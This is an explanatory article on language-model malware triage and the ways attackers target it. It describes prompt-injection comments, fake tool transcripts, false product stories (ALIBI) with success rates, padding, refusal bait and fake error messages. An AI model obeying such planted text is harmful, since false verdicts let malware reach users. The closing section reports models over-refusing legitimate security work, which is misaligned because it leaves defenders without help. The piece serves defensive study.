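# Defending AI-assisted malware analysis: comparing several models and treating a missing answer as a failed check

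## How language models inspect suspicious files

Malware analysis means finding out what an unknown file does and whether it is safe to run. Security teams have long split that work between automatic tools, which look at every file, and human specialists, who look at very few. Since about 2023 they have also used large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can read a script, or a description of a program, and explain in plain language what the code appears to do. Some malware authors now write their files expecting a language model to analyze them.

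ESET, a Slovak security company, disclosed one such file at the end of August 2026. It was a VBScript, a small program in a Windows scripting language, that a group known as UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers had written a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs the script. According to ESET, they meant the request to stop an AI code scanner before it reached the malicious code, because language models decline such requests. ESET named the trick GuardBreaker.

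The script's actual purpose was to install MATCHBOIL, a downloader that only the group UAC-0099 uses. ESET's *MATCHBOIL*, a technical study of October 2026, describes the usual infection route. The victim follows a link in a targeted phishing email to an archive, opens it and runs the VBScript by hand. The script downloads and starts MATCHBOIL, which then downloads a further payload from the attackers' server. ESET judges with medium confidence that UAC-0099 is Russia-aligned, based on the group's choice of targets.

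ESET reported an attempt to disrupt AI analysis, but named no product that the comment defeated. The comment suggests only that UAC-0099 expected an AI system somewhere in its target's defences. That would fit the group's other habits, since its recent attacks also checked for signs of IDA and Wireshark, two tools that human analysts use. The idea was not new, as The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) mentions Python packages that carried similar bait in June.

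ESET drew two recommendations from the case. The first is that no language model should have sole authority to decide that code is safe; other models, other kinds of analysis and people should check its output. The second is that a lack of output should trigger further checks. To follow this advice, a business has to know what its AI tool inspects, where the tool fits in its decision process, and what happens when the tool returns nothing.

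### Triage with and without a model

VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through more than 70 antivirus engines, receives over two million samples a day (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, *Reversing at Scale*, 2025). Nobody can study that many files closely, so triage first sorts them into those to clear, those to block and those to examine further. Most triage uses four older methods.

Static analysis examines a sample without running it. A tool reads the file's headers, signing certificate, readable text (strings) and imports (the operating system functions it uses). A supposed calculator that imports functions for recording keystrokes is worth a closer look. Static analysis is safe and takes little computation, but malware authors often compress or encrypt their code so that little of it is readable until the program runs.

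A signature is a pattern that analysts have taken from known malware. Many analysts write signatures in YARA, a language in which a rule lists strings or byte sequences and sets how many of them must appear for a match. Rules are fast, and a misleading comment elsewhere in the file doesn't affect the match. However, somebody has to see the malware before they can write a rule for it. As an indication of the pace, Google Threat Intelligence's weekly release *May 25th, 2026* (2026) covered three newly tracked malware families.

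A sandbox is an isolated machine on which the defender runs the sample and records the files it writes, the servers it contacts, and the settings it changes. Encrypting the code on disk matters much less here, because the program has to decrypt itself to work. However, malware can look for signs that it is in a sandbox and then do nothing of interest. MATCHBOIL's developers have added several such checks over the years.

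Human reverse engineering is the most thorough and slowest method. An analyst uses a disassembler or decompiler to turn the program's machine code into something a person can follow, then works out its logic. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) describes defenders spending hours on suspicious files. Quintero and colleagues say that even large operations manually reverse engineered fewer than 1% of new files, though at VirusTotal's volume 1% would still be 20,000 files a day.

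A language model fills the gap between the fast methods and the slow one by doing roughly what a junior analyst does on a first reading, even for files that match no known pattern. Quintero and colleagues tested this on 18 October 2025 with Code Insight, VirusTotal's model-based analyser. They ran it on all 9,981 Apple programs first submitted to VirusTotal that day, without giving it antivirus results or other background. The antivirus engines together flagged 67 files, and Code Insight flagged 164. Manual review showed that 30 of the engines' detections were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. Code Insight also caught real malware that every engine had missed, including a program that downloaded and ran a second script and sent local data to the attackers.

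The model also made mistakes. Many of its extra detections were grey cases such as adware and licence-key generators, and one was a harmless component of Hopper, a legitimate disassembler. The model described that component's behaviour correctly but misjudged its purpose, because it had only the file and didn't know which program it belonged to. The miss rate (the share of malicious samples called benign) is also unknown, since Quintero and colleagues report no review of the more than 9,700 files that neither side flagged.

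In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype agent that operates decompilers and other tools itself, reviews their output and labels the file malicious or benign. Microsoft tested it on a set of hard files that would normally go to expert reverse engineers and reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*. So about nine in ten of the files it called malicious were malicious, but it missed about 74% of the malware in the set. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a weak guide to how a current one would score. They do show that a tool can usually be right when it flags a file, even though the lack of a flag is a poor reason to clear one.

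A model's prose can hide its errors. In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the German security company complains about AI-written reports that look convincing and win praise online despite being full of errors.

### One sample through the pipeline

Suppose a company's download filter intercepts the UAC-0099 script and passes it to an AI-assisted pipeline. Designs vary, but the pipeline usually consists of an evidence builder, a system prompt, a model, a structured verdict and some automatic action, in that order.

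The evidence builder is an ordinary program that turns the sample into something a language model can read. Compiled programs need it most. Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Byte Model* that general-purpose language models cannot take in raw program bytes and answer questions about them. They built an experimental model that can, partly because the conversion tools are expensive and make errors. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALIBI* that a full-sized program written out as bytes is also too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, so practical systems pass on a selection. For Apple programs, Code Insight selects the points where execution starts, the key imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of some functions, and sends them all to Google's Gemini model in one call.

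The model cannot judge code that the evidence builder leaves out. A script is already text, so a basic builder may pass it on whole, including its comments.

The next part is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It typically gives the model its role (a malware analyst), the question, the permitted labels and the format of the reply. The pipeline puts the evidence after the system prompt and sends both to the model.

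The model's reply has to be structured because another program will read it. In the set-up Choi and colleagues studied, the reply contains a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation of the reasoning for people to read. Software acts on the verdict. It might delete a malicious file, queue a suspicious one for an analyst and deliver a benign one to the user.

The security vendor OPSWAT labels a file "benign" if it matches a list of known good software or carries a valid certificate from a reputable maker, and "no threat" if the scanner found nothing typical of malware. Neither label leads to action, but only "benign" rests on positive evidence about the file's origin. When a language model clears an unfamiliar script, its verdict is usually closer to "no threat".

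The software also needs a rule for when no label comes back. It can let the sample through (failing open) or hold it until another check finishes (failing closed). GuardBreaker can only help an attacker if the pipeline fails open or a person mistakes a missing label for a clean result.

### Systems in use

Code Insight began in early 2023 with PowerShell scripts (another Windows scripting language) under 25 kilobytes. By late 2025 it also covered Office documents with macros, PDFs, browser extensions, software packages and compiled Apple programs. It does not produce a result for every file. Google Threat Intelligence's *November 24th, 2025* (2025) says private reports will include its summaries "whenever possible".

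Google also sells an agent that does more than read a file once. It decompiles programs for Windows, Linux and Android, removes layers of obfuscation and compares its findings with sandbox results. The agent has been generally available since February 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence's *Release Notes* (2026) show that the company was still extending it in late November. Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) explain in *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* that an easily overlooked choice in the upload menu determines whether a file is run. If an analyst uploads the file "as context", the model only reads its text, whereas the option to analyse the file runs it in a sandbox. They add that some samples may still need reverse engineering by hand.

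In Microsoft's Defender portal, the Copilot assistant writes a summary as soon as an analyst opens a file's page. According to Microsoft, the summary combines existing detections, certificates, the system functions the file calls and the strings inside it. For scripts, Copilot explains what the code does and whether it is malicious. Microsoft warns that the system may be unable to process very long inputs, that responses may be delayed by up to several minutes and that requests may be throttled when demand is high. Any of these limits can leave an analyst without a complete answer, even when no attacker is involved. Microsoft tells customers to have a qualified analyst review the output before anyone acts on it.

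AI agents also use these results. In June 2026 VirusTotal (2026) described a plugin for an AI agent called Hermes. The plugin computes a fingerprint of each file the agent writes, attaches VirusTotal's verdict and inserts snippets of Code Insight's text into the agent's context. One model therefore reads another model's description of a file, with no analyst in between to catch any errors.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

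The Windows script interpreter can ignore comments because VBScript's grammar marks exactly where each one starts and ends. A language model has no equivalent rule for separating instructions from evidence. When a pipeline calls the model, software joins the system prompt and the evidence into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Special markers show where the operator's part ends, and developers train their models to give that part priority. This training makes a model likely to do so, but no mechanism enforces it.

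Malware triage deliberately puts hostile text into the model's input. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an analysis for Cisco's Talos research group, Fetterman (2026) attributes the weakness to the model receiving the analyst's question and the file's contents together. The model may then follow a sentence in the file that resembles an instruction. Choi and colleagues stress that the malware author needs no access to the system prompt or the model, because the evidence builder delivers the text.

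Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model takes as an instruction or as trusted fact. The text might tell the model to report the file as clean, or it might be a false product description that makes spying functions look like normal features of a security tool. It doesn't have to run as code, so the malware's author can add it without changing what the malware does.

ESET classes GuardBreaker as a very simple prompt injection, although its comment doesn't tell the model what verdict to give. The comment adds a second request to the analyst's. A model that tracks which request came from the analyst will treat the other as an oddity in the script, perhaps a reason for suspicion. If the model responds to the comment instead, it refuses and the analysis ends. Socket, a company that monitors software packages for malware, said the danger of the June bait lies in weak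 pipelines that feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data. The Hacker News quotes Socket's list of possible results, which includes refusal, confusion and premature classification.

### Refusals and blocks

Bait of this kind can cut an analysis short through two separate mechanisms. One is a refusal by the model itself. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the model replies that it will not help. The pipeline's software can record this as a successful call because the connection worked and text came back, even though the reply contains no verdict.

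A guardrail is a filter, often a smaller classifier, that the provider runs on the model's input and output. If it blocks the input, the main model never receives the sample. If it blocks the output, it may withhold a correct verdict. The pipeline then gets an error code, an empty reply or a partial one, depending on the provider.

A clearer system prompt, which explains that the text comes from a hostile file, may stop a model from refusing but have no effect on a filter that reacts to the forbidden topic wherever it appears. Filters also change without any action by the customer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as in the previous model. A sample blocked one month may get an answer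 the next, and a provider could just as easily make its filter stricter.

ESET mentions both a scanner's safety guardrails and models' refusal of certain kinds of request, but does not say which UAC-0099 hoped to trigger. The attackers did not need to choose, since the same comment can trigger either.

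## Files that lead the model to a wrong verdict

The most GuardBreaker could do was leave a pipeline without an answer. Other malware authors want the model to return a well-formed "benign", which the software that reads the model's output will accept like any other verdict. Some write commands to the model, and some supply an innocent explanation for what the code does. Others, perhaps without thinking of AI at all, put a few malicious lines in megabytes of harmless code. A false "benign" is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks just like the replies the pipeline gets for clean files.

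### Commands to the model

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program named Skynet to VirusTotal. Its author had included a passage telling any AI model to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and answer that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) says the program looks like a test version. For example, it reads the victim's login keys but only prints them. The passage for AI models was one of several evasion methods, as the program also runs six checks for signs of a virtual machine, where sandboxes usually run.

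The researchers gave the file to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the model behind the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and noted the attempted injection, so the command gave the defenders one more piece of evidence. However, a test of one file on so few models is weak evidence about other files or models, and Check Point Research thought the command was clumsily worded.

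Talos traces the practice to an earlier script, FRUITSHELL, which opens a connection from the victim's computer and lets the attacker run commands on that computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI models that they need not analyze the file and claims that it generates prime numbers, though it contains no code to do so. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None is a variant of FRUITSHELL, and they range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos tracks as ROZESHELL.

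The comment's spread is weak evidence that it works. Copying it takes almost no effort, and malware authors who had measured its effect would probably have started changing the wording.

Talos has confirmed four malware families that carry text meant to influence AI analysis: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. They account for 84 distinct samples, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. That is very few compared with the two million files VirusTotal receives each day, even though Talos searches for such text deliberately. The true number is probably higher, because the count covers only confirmed families.

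The technique has also spread beyond trial versions like Skynet. MANTLEMAZE, for example, abuses vulnerable drivers to disable a computer's security software, according to *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), a newsletter summary of the Talos survey. Cadieux also mentions "template spraying", a more advanced method aimed at particular language models. The name presumably refers to chat templates, the sets of markers around the operator's instructions. Each family of models has its own markers, so a malware author who doesn't know which model will read the file might imitate several.

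In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The survey applies this figure only to the best techniques, which implies that the others did worse, although Cadieux gives it as the rate for the techniques in general. The rate is far too high to dismiss, but it will change with the model, the system prompt and the evidence builder, so a security team can't assume that it holds for its own pipeline.

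A command in a file is more likely to work if the model doesn't recognise it as part of the file. Crawford, Phillips and McClure tested this on an AI agent that uses the decompiler Ghidra (*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security, 2026). The agent requests a function's code from Ghidra, reads the output and may then request more. The researchers gave a program hidden text that imitates the record of such an exchange. The text presents Ghidra's real output as faulty and offers code from a different program as the corrected version. The model then treats the false code as the result of its own second request.

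An automatic search varied the wording until Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave a wrong answer. The researchers then tried the method on four harmless programs. One prints a greeting, but the model reported that it prints Fibonacci numbers. Another creates a certain file if it doesn't already exist, but the model reported that it adds two numbers.

All four programs led both Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, to wrong verdicts, although the researchers had not tuned the wording for the larger model. GPT-OSS-120B listed the greeting among the text that the first program prints, but left it out of its conclusion. In another case, it explained the leftover text as reused old code. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare a file using a small model on their own computer and then use it against a larger one.

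Four successes don't give a success rate, and these programs were far simpler than real malware. Crawford and colleagues say the method still needs testing on leading commercial models and on more complex programs. Ghidra also cuts off any string longer than 2,048 characters, so the false code has to fit within that limit. A human analyst who opened the program would easily notice such a long and pointless string.

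### False explanations

ALIBI, an attack that Choi and colleagues designed, gives the model a false description of the file rather than commands. The researchers added a small, never-executed block of text to compiled malware. The text presents the file as part of a real endpoint security product, which companies install to watch their computers for attacks, and gives innocent reasons for behaviour that an analyst would normally find suspicious. The researchers also changed details such as the version number and build date to match, but left the program's imports and executable code unchanged.

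An attack can succeed even when the evidence builder works perfectly. The model receives all the suspicious imports but misinterprets their purpose. Real security products also watch other programs, take screenshots and start automatically with the computer, so a malicious file's claim to be one is plausible. The model follows its system prompt and still produces an orderly argument for the wrong conclusion.

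For the main test, the researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the unmodified files malicious. It gave the other 15 a milder verdict, so the researchers dropped them to avoid inflating the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged modified versions of the remaining 35. A second test used 40 malicious Linux programs and a version of the story adapted to Linux. Each model got one call per file and could answer benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious.

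The researchers measured success in two ways:

- The strict success rate is the share of the originally malicious verdicts that become benign after the change.
- The soft success rate is the share that become anything other than malicious, so it also counts suspicious and unknown.

The soft rate matters because analysts usually deal with malicious files first, so a file marked suspicious may wait in the queue while the malware is already running. Gemini's first verdict is the starting point for all three models on the Windows files. The Linux rates are shares of all 40 files.

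| Files | Model | Strict success rate | Soft success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (35) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% (30 files) | 88.6% (31) |
| Windows (35) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% (25) |
| Windows (35) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% (15) |
| Linux (40) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% (16) | 45.0% (18) |
| Linux (40) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 2.5% (1) |
| Linux (40) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 7.5% (3) |

The researchers also tried direct commands on Gemini, using the same 35 Windows files, and no verdict changed to benign. A team that tested this model only with commands would have concluded that it was safe, even though a false story led it to a wrong verdict on 30 of the 35 files.

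In a separate comparison on Gemini, the choice of story made a large difference. Claiming that the file was a harmless academic sample turned 40.0% of the verdicts benign. The figure was 51.4% when the file was presented as part of an authorised penetration test, in which a company pays people to attack its systems, and 82.9% when it was presented as a security product. The security product story gives a reason for each suspicious feature, while the academic story only denies that the file is harmful, without explaining why it would need to record the screen.

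The forged version numbers and dates seem to have added very little. The security product story turned 29 verdicts benign without them and 30 with them, and when the researchers later repeated the test with them, the count was 29. That repeat was part of a defence test, in which a warning in the system prompt roughly halved the number of benign verdicts.

The Linux results also suggest that the story has to fit the program to mislead a model. Many of the Linux files resembled botnet malware for routers and other small devices, and a story about a product that protects company computers doesn't explain such files well. Gemini's strict rate fell by more than half, and the other two models almost always still answered "malicious".

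#### How to read the zeros and the soft rates

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a modified Windows file benign. With only 35 files, however, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence), which would be a serious problem for a company that receives a lot of malware.

The soft rates for these two models probably make the attack look stronger than it was. They measure change from Gemini's first verdict, so a file that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious both before and after the change still counts as a downgrade. Choi and colleagues list nine such files in their analysis of confidence scores. If those nine are among the 35, as seems likely, the attack can account for at most 16 of the model's 25 apparent downgrades. They list only one such file for Claude Opus 4.7, so that model's rate would hardly change.

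The harm from a downgrade depends on how the pipeline handles each verdict. The average size of the downgrades implies that GPT-5.5 Pro called 22 of its 25 downgraded files suspicious and three unknown, while Claude Opus 4.7 called all 15 of its downgraded files suspicious. A pipeline that holds suspicious files for an analyst still has a good chance of catching them. A pipeline that blocks only files marked malicious would have let through 25 of the 35 files with GPT-5.5 Pro and 15 with Claude, even though neither model called any of them benign.

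The story also lowered the models' stated confidence in the malicious verdicts they kept. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence fell by 0.074 on average, and Claude's by 0.019. These drops are small but could matter in a pipeline that acts only above a fixed confidence score.

When Claude kept its malicious verdict, it often treated the story as a warning sign. It reasoned that legitimate products rarely contain text defending themselves to reverse engineers, and it checked whether the imports matched the claimed product. Clumsier versions of the attack failed in a similar way in small pilot tests. For example, when details contradicted each other, the model concluded that the file was disguised as something else.

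Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, and Check Point Research was already listing it among the leading models in June 2025. Some of the gap between it and the other two may reflect a year of general progress. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to which company's current model is safest, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a ranking. The more lasting finding is that one capable model can label a file "benign" while another labels the same file "malicious".

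The results also depend on the evidence builder, which in this experiment passed on each file's printable text without marking which claims anyone had checked. The researchers did not test scripts, document macros or VirusTotal's Code Insight, which also uses a Gemini model but selects its evidence differently.

Changes meant to mislead the language model can also weaken conventional antivirus detection. Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus, detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files but missed 10 of those 39 after the change. Defender doesn't interpret the story, but the researchers attribute the misses to the added text and altered details, which disturbed the features that its signatures and other rules check.

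### Malicious code inside harmless code

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers found a script on Workers, the company's service for running customers' code on its own servers. It was one of a wave of proxy and VPN tools that users were trying to run there. It contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, meant to assure AI reviewers that the code was legitimate and safe. Cloudflare (2026) tested whether such notices work and found that file size mattered much more.

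The researchers collected 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxies, with some file hosting and streaming abuse. They made 23 versions of each script, with between 1 and 1,000 notices scattered through the code, and had seven models label each version malicious or benign. Three were leading models and four were faster, cheaper ones, but Cloudflare doesn't name any of them. The experiment took 18,400 calls.

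The notices had mixed effects. With 20 in each script, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. Another cheap model lost five percentage points, one leading model stayed the same, and the other four caught more scripts. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models did better than on the untouched scripts. One rose from 65% to 91%, apparently because so much reassurance was itself suspicious. The effect also varied with the language of the notices. One model flagged 68% of the scripts with 1,000 English notices and 82% of those with 1,000 Russian ones.

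The fall from 90% to 67% is a real loss, but it left that model about level with the others, which caught between 64% and 75% of the same scripts. The original 90% is also hard to interpret because every script in the study was malicious or abusive. The study therefore couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged almost everything would have scored very well.

File size had a far larger effect. The table shows the average detection rate across the models.

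| Size of script | Number of scripts | No added notices | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Scripts grow this large when their developers bundle them with code libraries such as React, a common toolkit for building web pages. A bundle can contain thousands of lines of library code around a short passage that sends stolen data to a Telegram account. Honest developers routinely bundle their scripts too, so size alone is no reason to block one.

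#### Do a few comments work better than many?

Cloudflare also concluded that the notices are most effective at misleading the model when they make up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53.3% for those files, against 67.3% for the untouched scripts. When notices made up more than a quarter of the file, detection was 98% or higher. According to the researchers, a few notices influence the model subtly, while a large number make the attempt to deceive it obvious.

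File size is a simpler explanation for most of this. If 20 notices add 10 KB of text, they make up half of a script that was originally 10 KB long, but only about 0.25% of a 4 MB one. The group with under 1% notices must therefore consist mainly of large files, and the models missed most of the largest files even when they contained no notices.

The published figures allow a rough check. Detection of the untouched files over 100 KB averages about 51% when weighted by the number of scripts, close to the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to subtle notices. The 100 KB boundary is a reasonable guess, because about 62% of the versions with notices fall into the under-1% group and 64% of the scripts are larger than 100 KB. At the other end, the models already caught about 96% of the untouched scripts under 500 KB, so a rate of 98% or 99% for files full of notices is only slightly better.

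The table compares the same scripts with and without notices, which is fairer. Adding 20 notices lowered detection by about five percentage points for files over 3 MB and raised it by about five points for files under 100 KB. Notices may therefore help an attacker a little in a very large file, but the 14-point drop in Cloudflare's headline comparison mostly reflects which files were in the group.

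The cheap model that fell to 67% fits this pattern. With 20 notices added, the seven models together missed almost no scripts under 500 KB, so at least 30 of that model's 33 misses must have been among the 46 larger scripts. The notices changed its verdicts almost only where the malicious code was already hard to find.

#### Code the model never reads

Large files cause misses in two ways, and the study only partly separates them. The first is truncation. The models could accept between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of text, so none could read a script larger than 3 MB in full. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts, and if the malicious lines were in the part they cut, no model could have found them.

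The second is dilution, where the model receives the malicious lines but overlooks them among everything else. Cloudflare reports that this happened even when the model received the whole file. The evidence for dilution is weaker, because only 13 scripts were between 500 KB and 3 MB, and the models caught about 70% of those. The very low detection rates all come from files that no model read to the end.

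The type of script may also have affected the results. The researchers compared different scripts of different sizes, rather than adding more and more library code to one malicious script. If the large scripts were more often proxy tools, which look less obviously harmful than phishing pages, some of the misses would be unrelated to length.

Extra harmless material doesn't always help an attacker. When Choi and colleagues added many harmless imports to Windows malware in a pilot test, the larger file and noisier import list exposed the manipulation. The padding stood out because their evidence builder gave the model a structured summary of each program. Cloudflare's models, by contrast, had to find the malicious lines in the source code.

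Newer models with larger context windows should reduce truncation, but an attacker can respond by adding another library. A pipeline can record how much of each sample the model received. If the model read only the first 2.8 MB of a 6 MB script and answered "benign", the verdict covers less than half of the file, and the pipeline should treat it as a missing answer. Two of the leading models in Cloudflare's test began to return garbled text or refusals at 1,000 notices, which are more obvious cases of missing answers.

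## Files that stop the model from answering

Some malware authors try to stop the model from giving a verdict. If a company's scanner blocks only the software packages that a model calls malicious, a package gets through when the model refuses to answer. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) describes this flaw as treating "no answer" as "nothing found".

A missing answer is probably also easier to cause than a wrong verdict. The false product description in the ALIBI attack had to explain what a program did, and it worked much less well on Linux files that it didn't fit. Text that provokes a refusal doesn't have to match the program, so an attacker can paste the same text into any file. But a missing answer helps the attacker only if the pipeline fails open, whereas a false "benign" can get through a pipeline that handles missing answers correctly.

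### Forbidden subjects in the Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a worm that steals passwords and access keys from software developers and uses them to publish infected versions of the developers' packages. In early June 2026, a variant called Hades reached PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to SC Media, the security company Socket reported 37 infected files across 19 packages on 7 June, and 23 more infected package versions the next day. Many of the packages were genuine tools for biological research, and others had names that imitated popular packages.

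Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, examined six packages that the attackers published within a minute on 8 June. In one of them, the malware is in a JavaScript file of about 5.4 MB. The first 99 lines are a comment written to look like a classified briefing, with a statement that the model's safety rules are suspended and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the working code is on line 101.

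A tool that classifies a file by its first hundred lines would therefore read only the bait. A tool that tried to pass on the whole file would run into a size limit, since none of the models in Cloudflare's test could take in more than 2.8 MB.

Cohen points out that the bait would also work at the end of a file if a guardrail checks the whole input at once. Putting it first matters for agents that read a file piece by piece, because they may stop before they reach any code. It also reduces the chance that a partial analysis will report something suspicious before the agent stops.

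Zscaler compared three waves of the campaign and found text aimed at AI scanners only in Hades. However, Cohen found similar text in a Shai-Hulud package on npm, the JavaScript registry, so the tactic was not confined to Python. The attackers also seem to have tried more than one approach. ESET mentions that StepSecurity, another company that followed the campaign, found a passage telling models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

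Despite the bait, PyPI quarantined all six packages within half an hour of publication, after Endor Labs, Raj's company, reported them. The attackers had used a JavaScript tool to upload Python packages, a warning sign that a defender can notice without reading the files.

### One file, several ways of asking

Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested the bait by giving the npm file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, through the API (the interface other software uses to call a model), through the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's response over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of the open model Qwen all read the file to the end and pointed out both the planted text and the hidden code.

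The Gemini result is a warning for anyone who builds a pipeline, because pipelines use the API. A developer who tried the file in the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that the scanner could handle it.

The blocked models were analyzing the file correctly. Cohen could watch the analysis appear because some interfaces display a reply while the model is still writing it. The model had begun to note the obfuscated code, the command that runs it and the planted text when the guardrail replaced everything with a refusal. A pipeline that waits for the finished reply would receive only the refusal. A more capable model behind the same guardrail wouldn't have solved this problem, because the analysis was already going well.

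This was a small test, and its results apply to the apps and API settings of June 2026. Cohen used one file and doesn't say how many times each model received it or which versions were tested. Cohen also doesn't report a run without the bait, which would have shown whether the guardrails reacted to the weapons text or to the malware itself, since malware can also trigger a provider's filters. The test does show that whether a model answers questions about a file can depend on how the customer accesses the model.

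### False system errors

An AI agent examines a file in many steps, and it may stop early if it concludes that it can't continue. macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers, contains fake error messages meant to cause this. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a 3.5 KB block of text containing 38 invented system messages. Some report that an access token has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that an operation has failed repeatedly. Others are false warnings about security flaws. The messages average less than 100 characters, so the block could pass for an ordinary error log.

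The block also imitates the markers that a triage program puts around a sample to separate it from the program's own instructions. A model that is fooled may conclude that the sample has ended and that the errors come from the system it is running on. Crawford and colleagues' attack on the Ghidra agent also imitated output from the agent's tools, but did so to supply false code. The Gaslight author apparently wanted the agent to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

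Fake errors can work without triggering a guardrail, because a full disk is not a forbidden subject. An open model without any filter could still treat the messages as real. A company that switches to an unfiltered model to avoid refusals may remain just as exposed to them.

SentinelLABS studied the program without running it and reports no test of the fake messages on a model, so this case doesn't show whether they work. Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later the antivirus engines there still did not detect it. That isn't evidence that the messages work, since they were meant for language models, not conventional scanners. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

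SentinelLABS also mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code with a special string intended to stop Claude Code from analyzing it. The string would presumably have little effect on another company's model. But an attacker can use the weapons text in Hades and the fake errors in Gaslight without knowing which model will read the file.

### Filler and broken replies

Attackers can use filler text to keep a model from reading malicious lines, just as they can with ordinary library code (see the previous section). ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a stock phrase of chatbot flattery tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. The attacker apparently hoped to exhaust the model's context window.

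A rough calculation suggests this could work against models with small input limits. The phrase is about 25 characters long, so 20,000 copies would take up half a megabyte and 90,000 copies a little over two megabytes. Either amount alone would have exceeded the smallest model limit in Cloudflare's test (376 KB), but the model with the largest limit would probably still have had room for the malicious script.

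The effect of an overlong file depends on the software around the model. If the provider rejects the request, the pipeline gets an error and no verdict. If the pipeline shortens the file to fit, the model may see only filler and correctly report that it found no malicious code, which results in a false "benign" verdict for the sample.

Saturation can also break the format of a model's reply, as happened with two of the leading models when Cloudflare added 1,000 reassuring notices to each malicious script. The models did not classify the scripts as safe, but a program that blocks a script only if it receives a properly formatted "malicious" verdict would have let these through.

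Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened, which makes its other results harder to interpret. The two models with broken replies also seemed to get better at detection with 1,000 notices, one rising from 67% to 76% and the other from 62% to 75%. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies from at least some of its tables. If it excluded them here too, that may explain part of the improvement. For example, if ten of the first model's 100 replies had been unusable, 76% of the other 90 would be about 68 scripts, hardly more than the original 67. For a pipeline that fails open, the relevant figure is the number of scripts blocked out of all 100.

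### Refusals without bait

Models also refuse legitimate security work when nobody has planted anything. The most detailed study of this, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation is a single request and reply. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

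| Conversations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| User states their authorisation | 21.8% |
| User doesn't state it | 11.6% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues argue that the models reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one and gave too little weight to its purpose. Malware analysts can hardly avoid that resemblance, because they have to describe what the malware does.

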